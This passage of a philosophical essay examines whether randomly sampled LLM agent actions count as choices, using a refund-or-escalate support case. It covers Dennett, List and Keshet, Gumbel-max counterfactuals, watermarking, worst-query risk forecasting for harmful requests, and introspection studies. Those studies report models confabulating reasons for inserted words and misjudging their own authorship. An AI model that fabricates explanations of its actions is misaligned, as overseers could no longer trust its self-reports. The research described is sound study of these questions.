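An average rate of 1 per cent can come from two different problems. One query in a hundred may always cause the harmful action, or every query may cause it 1 per cent of the time. Either way, a thousand randomly selected queries will almost certainly produce at least one harmful action. The sampler's draw determines whether a particular customer suffers only in the second case. In the first, luck determines which customer sends a query that causes the action, much as it determined whether a child ran into the driver's path. The company can find that fault by rerunning the query, but greedy decoding would not remove it.

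Small tests can easily miss both kinds. If the average rate is 1 per cent, a test of 100 independent queries finds nothing 37 per cent of the time. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate how p, the risk of the worst query, grows with the number of queries. They take the ten riskiest queries in a test and fit a line that relates −log(−log p) to the logarithm of the number of queries, so −log p shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. For example, if the riskiest query in 100 has a risk of 0.0001 and the riskiest in 1,000 has a risk of 0.001, the forecast for the riskiest in 100,000 is about 0.02.

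They tested this on requests for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the corresponding base models. Forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true worst-query risk 86 per cent of the time. Across all their settings, the figure was 72 per cent, and the method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases. Most of these experiments measured the probability of particular harmful text, which took less computation than sampling many full answers, and the models are now old. The results don't give a failure rate for a present-day support agent, but they show that a developer can often estimate a rare risk before it causes harm, which makes it harder to claim that nobody could have foreseen it.

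The law deals with people who create risks without knowing whom they will hurt. Negligence is broadly a failure to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk, and a victim can usually claim compensation only if harm results. Liability for negligence therefore depends on both the odds and the outcome. If a deletion costs a customer $500 and happens in 1 per cent of runs, the expected loss is $5 per run. A company that declined to spend 20 cents per run on a check that would catch nine deletions in ten would struggle to show that it took reasonable care. Under strict liability, it would have to compensate the customer however careful it had been.

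Both approaches make people or companies liable. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin's view that the key question is "how to allocate rights and duties among *human beings*". They think the law will also need to penalise AI agents directly, because agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews. They propose a kind of corporation that humans own and AIs run. It could hold property and lose it in a lawsuit, which would give the AIs in charge a reason to avoid causing harm. They argue that a penalty on the wrong AI wouldn't deter the one that did the damage.

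Random variation complicates the question of which AI is the wrong one to penalise. Suppose two copies of an agent have the same weights, instructions and temperature, so each has the same 1 per cent chance of deleting a customer's records, and one copy does. The threat of a penalty could not have changed u, the sampler's random number, in that run. It could change the 1 per cent chance if the penalty reaches someone who can lower it, such as the company, the developer or an AI manager with authority to add a check. If deterrence is the aim, the copy that deleted the records is therefore no better a target than the copy that didn't.

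## Seeds, pseudorandom numbers and what the agent would have done otherwise

In the rollback argument, u came from a physical process that nothing earlier determines. In an ordinary support agent, the seed fixes u, so the agent with the broken parcel could only draw 0.85 and escalate. Some philosophers would conclude that it could not have issued a refund. Others think that the source of the number does not affect anything worth wanting from a choice.

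### Lotteries drawn in advance

Dennett compares two lotteries in his book *Elbow Room* (1984). In one, the organisers sell the tickets and then draw the winning number. In the other, they draw the number before selling any tickets and lock it away. Dennett considers the second lottery just as fair, since every ticket has the same chance as in the first and no buyer can exploit a number she doesn't know. If the world is deterministic, all chance events resemble the second lottery, and he thinks we lose nothing by that.

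A seed fixes the pseudorandom number u that the sampler uses, but even with u set to 0.85, the action still depends on the network's scores.

Dennett later made a similar point with Christopher Taylor, in a passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?*. They describe a chess computer that uses pseudorandom numbers at some of its choice points. When restarted from cold, it goes through exactly the same states again. They still think true indeterminism would add no worthwhile opportunities or abilities, because pseudorandom numbers are so good that "no ordinary mortals can tell the difference".

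Dennett's discussion of Kane in *Freedom Evolves* (2003) relies on the same idea. If good pseudorandom noise replaced the undetermined events in the businesswoman's brain, neither she nor anyone else would notice a change in how she decides. Kane can accept this and still object, because he requires that a choice have no sufficient cause for which the agent isn't responsible. A seed set by an engineer, together with the text and the program, is sufficient for the escalation. Whether a choice had a sufficient cause is a question about its origin, which can matter even if nobody can detect the difference. The Information Philosopher's *Dennett's Indeterminism Challenge* also argues against Dennett that quantum randomness breaks the causal chain that would otherwise fix everything in advance.

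A quantum generator would meet Kane's objection to the seed, but only if it produced the numbers as the agent was choosing. A company could buy a file of quantum numbers that a laboratory recorded last year and have the agent read them in order. Nothing determined those numbers when the generator produced them, but they all existed before the customer's parcel broke.

| Source of u | When the number is settled | What an exact rerun does | Who could predict the action |
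|---|---|---|---|
| Seed that an engineer set in advance | Before the customer writes | Repeats the action | Anyone with the seed, the program and the message |
| Seed taken from the clock | When the request arrives | Repeats the action if the engineer also resets the clock | Someone who also knew the exact time of arrival |
| File of recorded quantum numbers | When the laboratory made the recording | Repeats the action from the same place in the file | Anyone with the file, the program and the message |
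| Quantum device consulted at every draw | During the draw | May produce a different action | Nobody, if quantum events are undetermined |

The complaint doesn't affect any of these sources of random numbers, so replacing one with another doesn't give the agent a reason to escalate. The source matters more when somebody can exploit it. According to the same website, Dennett accepts that quantum numbers are better than pseudorandom ones for encryption, where an opponent may try to work out the sequence.

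Dennett's second lottery is likewise fair only if nobody who has seen the number can influence who gets which ticket. Suppose an operator wants a customer's case escalated, so she reads the complaint and then tries out seeds. If each seed has a 0.245 probability of producing an escalation, she has a 94 per cent chance of finding one that works within ten attempts. The seed and the draw would look ordinary in the log, but the operator would have chosen the escalation, just as Ana could choose the outcome when she saw the intervals before naming a number.

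### Alternatives at the level of the agent

List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, argues that a system can have alternatives even if its algorithm is deterministic. In his view, a system has free will if it is an intentional agent, has more than one course of action open to it, and takes one under the control of its beliefs and desires. An intentional agent pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. List judges whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that makes choices. Unlike Balaguer, he doesn't require consciousness.

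Many compatibilists drop the requirement that an agent could have done otherwise. List keeps it, but he points out that what is possible depends on how much detail a description includes. A complete description of the support agent's memory includes the state of the generator, so it leaves only one possible action. A description of the agent as an agent might mention only that it has read about a broken parcel, wants to satisfy the customer and wants to avoid paying false claims. Many memory states fit that description. Some lead to a refund and others to an escalation, so both actions are possible at this level.

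List doesn't think we use the coarser description only because we lack the details. Economists and political scientists explain what people do by describing the options they faced and how they valued them. A list of neurons firing couldn't replace these explanations, which presuppose that people had options. He thinks the same may be true of complex AI systems.

On this account, even a greedy agent has alternatives, so they don't depend on the sampler. Two complaints that amount to the same thing may be worded differently, and the wording may change which action the agent takes. Predictability doesn't count against choice either. List's friends know his preferences and can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink in a restaurant, but he still chooses it.

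Sampling causes more trouble for List's condition of control. He says that a mental state makes the difference to an action if the person wouldn't have acted without it and would have acted again with the same state in similar circumstances. His intention to vote "yes" makes the difference to his raised arm. A support agent at T = 1 fails the second part of this test, because with the same aims and a similar complaint it issues a refund only about two times in three. List also offers what he treats as a similar analysis, in which a state controls an outcome if changes in the state lead to systematic changes in the outcome. The agent passes that version, since a stronger aim of satisfying customers would produce more refunds. The two versions therefore give the same result for the raised arm but different results for an agent that samples. Under the first, stricter version, random draws reduce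 the agent's control without adding to its alternatives.

A sceptic could object that this standard for open possibilities is too easy to meet. A die has six possible results under any description that omits the details of the throw, and it doesn't choose among them. List answers that only a system best explained as a choosing agent has alternatives of the relevant kind. He excludes thermostats and simple chess computers, because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. The simplified parcel case, with three scores and one lookup, should be excluded for the same reason. A working agent that reads policies, looks up orders and asks for missing photographs has a better claim to be a choosing agent, though whether it has beliefs and desires is partly an empirical question.

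List also says that if an AI system met the conditions for free will, the whole system would have it, not the physical device that runs it, just as a person has free will and her brain doesn't. This supports attributing choices to the whole system rather than to the network or the sampler, provided that the system is an agent.

### Variation without a draw

Some language models give different outputs for the same input even with greedy decoding. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues attribute this to a combination of rounding, parallel processing and amplification within the network.

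Computers round the results of their arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. If a machine kept three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 would give 100, and adding another 0.4 would again give 100. Adding the two small numbers first would give 0.8, and adding that to 100 would give 101. Chips that run language models divide long sums among many processors, which may finish in a different order each time. According to Karelin and colleagues, the network's many layers can magnify a tiny difference until it changes the text. Deterministic methods exist but are usually slower, and Karelin and colleagues doubt that complete determinism is practical for the most advanced models.

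*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), by the company Thinking Machines Lab, gives a different main cause. A server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change how the server divides up its sums. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch size, but batch size depends on how many other people are using the service. Running an agent alone on a server could separate the two explanations. Its output should be the same every time if batch size is responsible, but should still vary if the cause is processors finishing in an unpredictable order.

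Either kind of error is usually too small to change a greedy agent's action. If "refund" leads by one point, it will still lead after rounding shifts its score by 0.01. But when the two best scores are almost equal, the error can change the action, and a customer's refund could depend on whether a stranger sent a message at the same moment. With sampling, a shift of 0.01 in the score would move the end of the "refund" interval from 0.665 to 0.667. The action would change only if u fell between those values, which happens in about one draw in 450.

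Karelin and colleagues go further and suggest that this unrepeatable variation may bring language models closer to living things, and may be necessary for a system to make genuine sense of its surroundings. Their evidence is mostly that unpredictability and better performance appeared together. This is weak evidence, because larger models need more parallel hardware and are also more capable for other reasons. They propose a test under which randomness has a constructive role only if removing it would affect the system's behaviour. If a support agent handled complaints equally well with perfectly repeatable arithmetic, the randomness in its arithmetic would fail this test. Randomness from the sampler is more likely to pass, at least for tasks where greedy decoding produces worse text.

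### Putting the noise into the scores

In the discussion of Harsanyi, the noise that made a random action look like a preference follows a Gumbel distribution, so engineers call this way of sampling the Gumbel-max trick. At T = 1, the sampler adds noise gᵢ = −log(−log uᵢ) to each score and picks the option with the highest total. Here is one set of random numbers for the broken parcel.

| Action | Score | Random number | Noise | Total |
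|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 2 | 0.20 | −0.48 | 1.52 |
| Escalate | 1 | 0.70 | 1.03 | 2.03 |
| Ask | 0 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The agent escalates, because a refund had poor luck and escalation had good luck.

To see why the odds come out right, rewrite the contest. The total zᵢ − log(−log uᵢ) is highest for the action with the lowest value of

(−log uᵢ) / exp(zᵢ)

This quantity has the same distribution as the waiting time for an alarm that goes off at random, at an average rate of exp(zᵢ). If several such alarms are running, the chance that a particular one goes off first is its share of the total rate. The rates here are 7.39 for a refund, 2.72 for escalation and 1 for a question. The refund alarm goes off first with probability 7.39/11.11, or 0.665, which is the softmax probability of a refund. The same argument applies to any list of scores.

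Suppose an engineer moves the noise from the sampler into the network. The network computes each score as wᵢ · h + bᵢ, and she adds fresh Gumbel noise to the offsets bᵢ before every token. The network's outputs are then 1.52, 2.03 and 0.37, and the sampler just picks the highest. The network now scores escalation highest, whereas in the original design it scored a refund highest and the sampler's noise then led to escalation. No one could tell from a record of the agent's actions which design produced them.

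This weakens the claim that the network weighs the options and the sampler then picks one. The claim correctly describes ordinary software, but it depends on where engineers put the noise, and they could have put it elsewhere without changing how the agent behaves. This also makes it harder to distinguish Mele's roulette wheel, which spins after a person has judged what is best, from a judgment that fluctuates. Psychologists have long modeled people's choices as fluctuating judgments. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) trace this approach to Louis Thurstone's 1927 work, which treats someone's preference between two things as a comparison of two noisy values. Thurstone used normally distributed noise, but in a model of this form only Gumbel noise gives exactly the softmax odds.

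Moving the noise doesn't make it a reason, however. In the new design, an engineer can still separate wᵢ · h, which depends on the complaint, from gᵢ, which doesn't. Someone who thinks choosing is responding to reasons can point to wᵢ · h in both designs, but she can't claim that it belongs to the network and the noise to something else.

The trick can also be used to watermark text so that somebody can later show that a model produced it. In a simple scheme, the software computes each uᵢ from a secret key and the last few tokens instead of drawing it at random, then adds the noise and picks the token with the highest total. To a reader without the key, the tokens look like ordinary draws. Someone with the key can recompute the numbers and check whether those for the tokens in the text are unusually high. The average uᵢ for a token that wins with probability p is 1/(1 + p), which is 0.60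 when p is 0.665 and 0.80 when p is 0.245. In text written without the key, the average is 0.5. Google's SynthID-Text (2024) also uses a secret key to influence which token the sampler selects while roughly preserving the odds, but it does this by running a tournament between candidate tokens.

In the simple scheme, the same key and the same text always give the same token. If the engineer reran the broken parcel case a thousand times, she would get the same action every time, even though refunds would still make up about 66.5 per cent of the actions across many differently worded complaints with the same scores. The company's key would settle every action in advance, but the company might not know or care what those actions were. As with a seed, the company would become the chooser only if it selected the key to get a particular result.

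### The same luck under a different prompt

The customer whose case the agent escalated might ask whether a clearer photograph would have got her a refund. The engineer can add one, run the agent a thousand times and report how often it refunds. But the customer asked about her own case, in which a particular random draw had already led the agent to escalate. Ravfogel and colleagues follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in distinguishing interventions, which involve changing something and observing new outputs, from counterfactuals, which concern how one particular past output would have differed.

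Once its sampling noise is fixed, the Gumbel-max version of a language model is deterministic, so an engineer can change the model, reuse the noise and see what it would have written. If she only has the finished text, she can sample noise values that would have produced it and reuse those. Ravfogel and colleagues applied this method to GPT2-XL and LLaMA3-8b, before and after edits that were supposed to change one thing, such as how the model treats gender. Some edits also changed unrelated continuations. Fresh noise would have hidden this, because two samples from even the same model usually differ.

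Chatzi and colleagues apply the same idea to changed prompts. The same group later used it to compare models, which takes fewer samples if every model is sampled with the same noise.

In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) apply this method to students' writing. Their software works out noise that would have led a language model to produce a student's text, then replays that noise with a prompt that asks for a better mark. The aim is to improve the text while keeping it similar to the original. On one collection of summaries, the requested marks agreed with an automatic grader's marks at 0.67, where 1 is perfect, compared with at most 0.33 for three other methods. One of those methods stayed closer to the original text but scored only 0.10 for agreement. McNichols and colleagues also trained their model for the task, so the comparison doesn't show how much replaying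 the noise contributed.

The researchers recovered the noise in that study using a model they chose. The noise doesn't record a real sampling process, because a student wrote the summary. This is harmless for teaching, but less so for a customer who wants to know what would have happened to her.

### Three answers to one question

Sander Beckers raises a related problem in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. Different samplers can give an action the same probability under every prompt and still imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular run.

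Suppose an action has a probability of 0.3 under the actual prompt and 0.6 under another, and that it occurred. One sampler produces the action when u, a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, is below 0.3 under the first prompt or below 0.6 under the second. Since the action occurred, u was below 0.3, so the same u would certainly have produced the action under the second prompt too. Another sampler gives the action the same probabilities, but produces it when u is below 0.3 under the first prompt or at least 0.4 under the second. With this sampler, the same u certainly wouldn't have produced the action under the second prompt.

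Beckers would answer 0.6. He treats the draw as basic chance, with no hidden number behind it to carry over from one prompt to the other. All that the actual run reveals is what happened under the actual prompt. If x is that prompt, y the actual output, x* the other prompt and y* a possible output under it, his rule is

P(y* would have occurred | x, y, x*) = P(y* | x*)

| How the draw works | Chance under the other prompt if the action occurred | Chance under the other prompt if it did not | Average over all runs |
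|---|---|---|---|
| Small u gives the action under both prompts | 1 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Small u under the first prompt, large u under the second | 0 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Basic chance | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The last column takes into account that the action occurs in 30 per cent of runs under the first prompt. That rate is the same in every row, so no number of ordinary reruns could show which row is correct.

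Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactuals depend on exactly how the sampler works and that they could have chosen a different mechanism. They defend theirs as simple and long used in research on decisions. With only two possible outcomes, their mechanism agrees with the first row. The second prompt favours the action more strongly, so any noise that led to the action under the first prompt would lead to it again.

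Beckers argues that such a choice biases the result towards outputs that resemble the actual one. He accepts that this bias is useful for some purposes, but not for finding the small change in a prompt that would have led to a different result. He also argues that the Gumbel-max method adds distortions with no clear purpose. In one example with three outcomes, the new prompt makes the outcome that actually occurred impossible and gives the other two probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. The Gumbel-max method changes these to 0.35 and 0.65, although he thinks nothing in the actual run justifies the change.

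Beckers's main argument concerns irrelevant details. If a sampler takes its seed from the clock, then what the agent would have written under another prompt depends on whether we also imagine that it was Wednesday instead of Tuesday. StatsChat's *Causation, counterfactuals, and Lotto* (2014) describes a similar case. A couple in New Zealand won the Lotto with a ticket from a kiosk where one of them had stopped for a bacon and egg sandwich. If the numbers were a random pick, they almost certainly wouldn't have won with a ticket from their usual supermarket, but buying at the kiosk didn't improve their chances. Beckers thinks that people who ask about a language model want to know about the model, and that the probabilities, unlike the clock, describe it.

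Beckers's own rule gives a strange answer when the change is trivial. Suppose the customer had added a full stop to her message and the probability of escalation had stayed at 0.245. The rule then gives only a 24.5 per cent chance that the agent would still have escalated. Yet if someone declines to bet on a coin toss and the coin lands heads, she will normally say that she would have won if she had bet on heads. She holds the result of the toss fixed, and it seems odd not to hold the support agent's draw fixed when the only change is a full stop. He could reply that a bet has no effect on the coin, whereas the network processes every full stop when it computes its scores. That is true, but it is a weak reason to treat the whole draw as undecided again.

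Keeping the seed doesn't reliably keep the same random number for a decision either, because each token uses up one number. If a clearer photograph led the agent to write one more word before it acted, the number that had selected the action would now select some other token, and an unrelated number would select the action.

In the single-token version of the parcel case, suppose a clearer photograph would have raised the score for a refund from 2 to 4, and its probability from 0.665 to 0.936. With the sampler from the original example, which puts "refund" first on the line, a refund would then be certain. The agent escalated, so u lay between 0.665 and 0.910, and all of those values now fall in the "refund" interval. With the Gumbel-max trick, the chance of a refund is only 0.81, because escalation's original margin was sometimes large enough to withstand the higher refund score. On Beckers's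 rule, it is 0.936. An honest engineer could give the customer any of these answers, and the differences between them have nothing to do with the photograph or the parcel.

### How far the answers can differ

For a single sampled action, whether reasons guided the outcome may therefore depend on how the sampler is written. But the odds limit how much the answer can vary between samplers. Suppose again that the agent refunds 66.5 per cent of customers whose parcels arrive broken and 5 per cent of those who just dislike the colour. Under any sampler with these odds, at most 5 per cent of the possible random numbers lead to a refund for the colour complaint. So at most 0.05/0.665, or 7.5 per cent, of the customers who got refunds for broken parcels would also have got one for disliking the colour. At least 92.5 per cent of those refunds depended on the damage. Under Beckers's rule the figure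 is 95 per cent, and under other samplers it could be as high as 100.

The same calculation is less helpful for the escalation. If the company's warnings about false claims raised the probability of escalation from 0.10 to 0.245, then between 59 and 100 per cent of escalations depended on the warnings, and Beckers's rule gives 90 per cent. When the probability doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the chance that the action would have occurred again could be anything from 0 to 1. Only the details of the sampler, if they count as part of the agent, could narrow that range.

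## The argument that sampling is not choosing

Even if the company's warnings led to the escalation, the agent may not have authored it. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, Keshet (2026) argues that language models don't author anything they output and so can't be morally responsible for it. Very little of the argument depends on randomness, although the title suggests that random sampling is the problem.

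### Keshet's premises

Keshet starts from the claim that people are morally responsible only for actions that express a commitment. Someone who deliberately deceives a friend has committed herself to a course of action, and the friend can blame her for it. Someone who hurts a bystander during an epileptic seizure has made no such commitment.

He then sets two conditions for commitment. The first is intrinsic intentionality, meaning that an agent's states are about something and mean something to the agent itself. A person who thinks there is a dog in an empty yard is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a colder room has only malfunctioned, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who read it. The second condition is that the agent can take its actions as its own. Someone who makes a promise knows what she has committed herself to, can tell whether she has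 kept it, and can stand by it or go back on it.

Keshet identifies free will with this kind of agency, which consists of acting for reasons and owning one's actions. Free will in his sense therefore doesn't require any action to be undetermined. His last premise is that transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, meet neither condition. He concludes that responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use the models.

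This conclusion is about responsibility, which is narrower than choice. A cat that walks past one bowl of food to eat from another has made a choice in the ordinary sense, though nobody holds it morally responsible. Even if all of Keshet's premises are true, the support agent might still choose as the cat does. To reach the claim in his title, Keshet needs a further premise, that choosing, like responsibility, requires commitment.

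### What the draw adds to the argument

Keshet gives several grounds for thinking that transformers meet neither condition.

| Ground | Does it also apply to greedy decoding? |
|---|---|
| Training fits the network to patterns in text and gives it no grasp of meaning | Yes |
| The network has little or no contact with the things its words refer to | Yes |
| The system has no single perspective from which it could endorse or disown an output | Yes |
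| Random selection makes outputs vary, but nothing deliberates or commits to one of them | No |

If an engineer switched the support agent to greedy decoding, Keshet's last reason would no longer apply, but he could still reach the same conclusion from the other three. He lists greedy decoding as a sampling strategy, although it uses no random numbers.

Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship", in reply to anyone who mistakes variation between runs for free choice. Libertarians such as Kane and Balaguer would agree that an undetermined event isn't enough for a free choice. But a random step that adds no authorship doesn't necessarily remove any. A composer who writes two endings for a song and tosses a coin between them is still the author of the ending she uses. So if the support agent isn't the author of anything, there must be a reason other than the random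 draw.

Keshet also writes, "Sampling is not used during training and is applied only at inference", that is, when people use the finished model. This is true of pretraining, in which the software compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next in a human text. If that text continued with an escalation, the software could calculate the network's loss as −ln 0.245, or 1.41, without sampling. But it is false of reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights according to how well the sampled outputs did.

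The mistake matters because Keshet uses it to describe a network that learns without generating anything for itself. Correcting it removes one reason to think a network couldn't have learned to tell its own outputs from other text. The correction doesn't refute his last premise, however, because a network could learn from its outputs without treating them as its own.

### Random selection and meaning

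Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, use random selection to distinguish a model's output from a speaker's assertion. They mainly argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models don't have them. If Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, what she means depends on whether she intends to refer to an animal or to sports equipment. If she has mistaken a cricket bat for an animal, she has said something false, even if everyone else hears a true remark about a cricket bat. When a model outputs the same sentence, they argue, nothing determines which kind of bat it is about.

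Defenders of the models reply that words can get their reference from the community that uses them. Someone who knows of the mathematician Peano only from one unreliable web page can still refer to him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do. They cite Saul Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark, and so doesn't use it to refer to the emperor. So the dispute is again about whether a network has even this minimal intention.

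They discuss random selection when they compare how Sita and a model answer a question. If someone asks Sita the way from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers the route and can describe it in many ways, all of which express the same proposition. The tokens that a sampler draws from have no shared meaning, and some are fragments that mean nothing. Each draw also constrains the later ones, so a model may give contradictory answers to the same question in different runs.

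It is fairer to compare Sita's answer with a model's whole answer than with a single token, which, like her first syllable, may not mean anything. The draws affect only the wording, as Sita's choice of words does, if all of the model's probable answers name the same train, but they also affect what the answer says if some of them name the wrong one. The support agent's draws affect both the wording and the content of its answers.

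Some evidence suggests that a model can settle on its subject before it starts to write. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, gave Llama-3.1-70B eight open prompts, such as one to think of a food and explain why it is interesting, and sampled 50 answers to each at a temperature of 1. For every prompt, the chat-trained version repeated its most common topic much more often than the base version repeated its own. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that a stable topic isn't an intention to communicate, because the network's internal states are open to many interpretations. That reply would apply equally to a model that uses greedy decoding, so it doesn't depend on randomness.

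Their conclusion also mostly doesn't apply to the agent's actions. An escalation isn't an assertion, and the agent's software passes the case to a colleague whether or not the tokens mean anything. The escalation could still be something the agent did, even if its apology to the customer is meaningless.

### The case for functional free will

Porter (2024) argues in *Moral Agency in Silico* that language models have a limited form of free will. Following Dennett, Porter counts a system as free if it deliberates, keeps its decisions consistent with its values and responds to reasons. Porter set the temperature to zero in the experiment to remove randomness, so the case for free will doesn't depend on sampling.

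Porter gave four models a dilemma about a self-driving car that could either kill two pedestrians or go off a cliff and kill its passenger. All four sacrificed the passenger. When Porter made the passenger the model's "mother", all four sacrificed the pedestrians. Porter then added pedestrians until each model changed its decision, and repeated the test with friends pleading.

| Model | Pedestrians at which it sacrificed its "mother" | The same with friends pleading |
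|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8 | 10 |
| o1-preview | 3 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 | 500 |
| Claude Opus | 5 | 30 |

Porter's hypothesis would have failed if the models had never changed their decisions. That test is easy to pass, since a one-line program that values each stranger at 1 and a mother at 5 would also save the mother over two pedestrians and sacrifice her to save six. The models' written answers also don't always fit their decisions. In one case, GPT-4 rated both options at −100 and still chose between them.

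Porter also asked the models to review their decisions. All four found inconsistencies, three disagreed with some of their decisions and two proposed changes to their moral frameworks. The one-line program cannot do this. However, Porter had asked them to look for inconsistencies and describe any cognitive dissonance, and then treated their descriptions as evidence that they had experienced it. A model that had learned how people write about inner conflict could produce the same descriptions without experiencing any.

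Martela (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and free will*, argues that agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and the means to act have functional free will. This concept leaves aside whether anyone is "truly free", as ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains. Martela takes his three conditions from List and also uses Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as having beliefs and desires when this helps to predict what it does. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he adds that developers pass on their own moral convictions when they tell an AI how to behave. Porter, who also follows Dennett, doesn't think this origin makes an agent's values any less its own.

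Porter and Martela assume that the right kind of functioning is enough for free will, which Keshet denies. More dilemmas of the same sort wouldn't persuade him, because he already accepts that models can produce sophisticated moral arguments.

Keshet makes a similar assumption on the other side. Functionalists hold that mental states are defined by what they do. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it, but functionalists also care about how internal states affect one another, so his reply misses much of their view. He replies to compatibilists that statistical correlations govern a model's behaviour and that the model doesn't evaluate reasons. But a process can be governed by statistical correlations and also evaluate reasons, just as a person can weigh reasons while her neurons follow physical laws. Keshet needs to show that the network's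 response to the word "broken" isn't an evaluation of a reason, and he mostly takes this for granted.

He says that each output comes from a computation that "does not involve self-reference or ownership". This claim is easier to test, because researchers can check whether a network processes its own outputs differently from text that someone else has inserted.

### Disowning an inserted word

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this on Anthropic's Claude models. Each model read a sentence and had to reply with a word that came to mind. Lindsey replaced the reply with a random word, such as "bread", and then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The models typically answered that the word was an accident.

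Lindsey then tried to give the model a false intention. To get a representation of bread, he recorded the network's activity just before it answered a request to talk about bread and subtracted its average activity for other words. He added this representation to the network's activity while it processed the original sentence, before the inserted reply, and repeated the question. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Claude Opus 4.1 now called the word an accident less often.

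Two controls make this result more convincing. One added the representation of an unrelated word, to test whether any interference would have the same effect. The other added the right representation after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, and did not produce a similar drop. The model's answer therefore depended partly on what the network had been computing before the word appeared. This is evidence that some outputs involve self-reference, at least in the sense that the network compares them with its own earlier states.

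The ability is unreliable, and the mechanism may be shallow. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect more strongly than the other models, and Anthropic trains its models to resist words that users insert into their responses. When a model accepted "bread" as its own, it also made up a reason for having thought of the word. A model's explanation of an action is therefore weak evidence that the stated reason caused the action.

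G. and Lindsey found a similar mechanism in Llama-3.1-70B. In one test, the model chose a food freely and then reported whether someone had inserted the start of its answer. The researchers replaced its stored results for the open question with results from a prompt about haggis. The model then reported an insertion that had never happened. They produced this false report in all eight subject areas they tried, though not always with the same timing. Lindsey worked on both studies, so the second isn't an independent replication.

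### Whether a network can recognise its own draw

No mechanism in the network could detect whether a token was sampled or typed, because both leave the network in effectively the same state. The network can compare a token with what it was likely to output, but it has no record of where the token came from.

Suppose an engineer overrides half of the support agent's actions, replacing each with one picked at random with equal odds. The best possible judge of who chose an action would use the probabilities below.

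| Action | Probability from the agent | Probability from the engineer | Chance that the agent produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 0.665 | 0.333 | 67% |
| Escalate | 0.245 | 0.333 | 42% |
| Ask | 0.090 | 0.333 | 21% |

This judge would attribute every refund to the agent and everything else to the engineer, and would be right about two-thirds of the time. It would wrongly attribute a third of the agent's actions to the engineer, including the escalation of the broken-parcel case. Longer texts are easier to judge. If each token is on average 10 per cent more likely to come from the agent than from another writer, the odds that the agent wrote a fifty-token text are about 117 to 1.

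In practice, models do much worse than the best possible judge on some texts. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred independent or blockbuster games. They kept the questions that a model answered consistently over seven rewordings, inserted text that argued for the opposite answer, and asked whether the model had written it. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 9 to 35 per cent of the inserted texts, depending on where they appeared, and never denied writing its own. Under the most effective questioning, it denied writing 95 per cent of inserted reasoning.

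The results on long programming tasks were less consistent. Some models, notably Gemini and GPT-5.2, were more likely to identify work as their own if it was successful. Claude Opus 4.6 denied writing almost everything, including most of its own successful work. Hidden formatting added by the testing software also changed the answers. A model's answer about whether it wrote something may therefore depend on quality or surface features as well as authorship.

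Models also react to their own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey gave five chat models answers from all five, and each predicted the next token with more certainty when the answer was its own. The base version of Llama showed no difference, and the effect was essentially absent in the smallest models they tested. Reinforcement learning on sampled outputs can't be the only cause, because the effect appeared in one model, OLMo 3, after training on example answers and before reinforcement learning. G. and Lindsey used simple prompts and older models, so their results may not carry over to an agent that also reads policies and database records.

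### Guessing the temperature

Temperature is even harder for a network to detect, because the sampler applies it after the network has computed the scores. In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) asked a Gemini model to write a sentence and then say whether its temperature was high or low. The model could sometimes estimate the temperature by reasoning about its sentence. They offered these as examples and didn't measure how accurate such estimates are.

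The support agent's actions give a little evidence about the temperature. Escalation has a probability of 0.117 at T = 0.5 and 0.307 at T = 2, so observing one escalation multiplies the odds of the higher setting over the lower one by 2.6. Anyone who knew the scores could make the same inference, so a network that could access its own scores should have an advantage over another model that has only the text.

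*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) looked for this advantage and found none. Models judged their own temperature no better than other models did from the same prompt and text. Models asked for a "crazy" sentence often reported a high temperature even when it was low. These reports seem to reflect general knowledge of what high-temperature text looks like, and they don't show that a model has special access to how its tokens were drawn.

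### What happens after an unlikely token

Researchers can study the effects of an unlikely draw by inserting the token themselves. G. and Lindsey fixed a context, appended one token from among the more and less likely candidates, and measured the entropy of the network's next prediction. If H is the entropy before the token, H′ the entropy after it, and S = −ln p the surprise of a token with probability p, their results roughly fit

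(H′ − H) / H ≈ a · (S − H) / H + β

where a and β are constants estimated from the data. A token is more surprising than expected if S is greater than H, and such tokens tend to leave the network less certain about what comes next.

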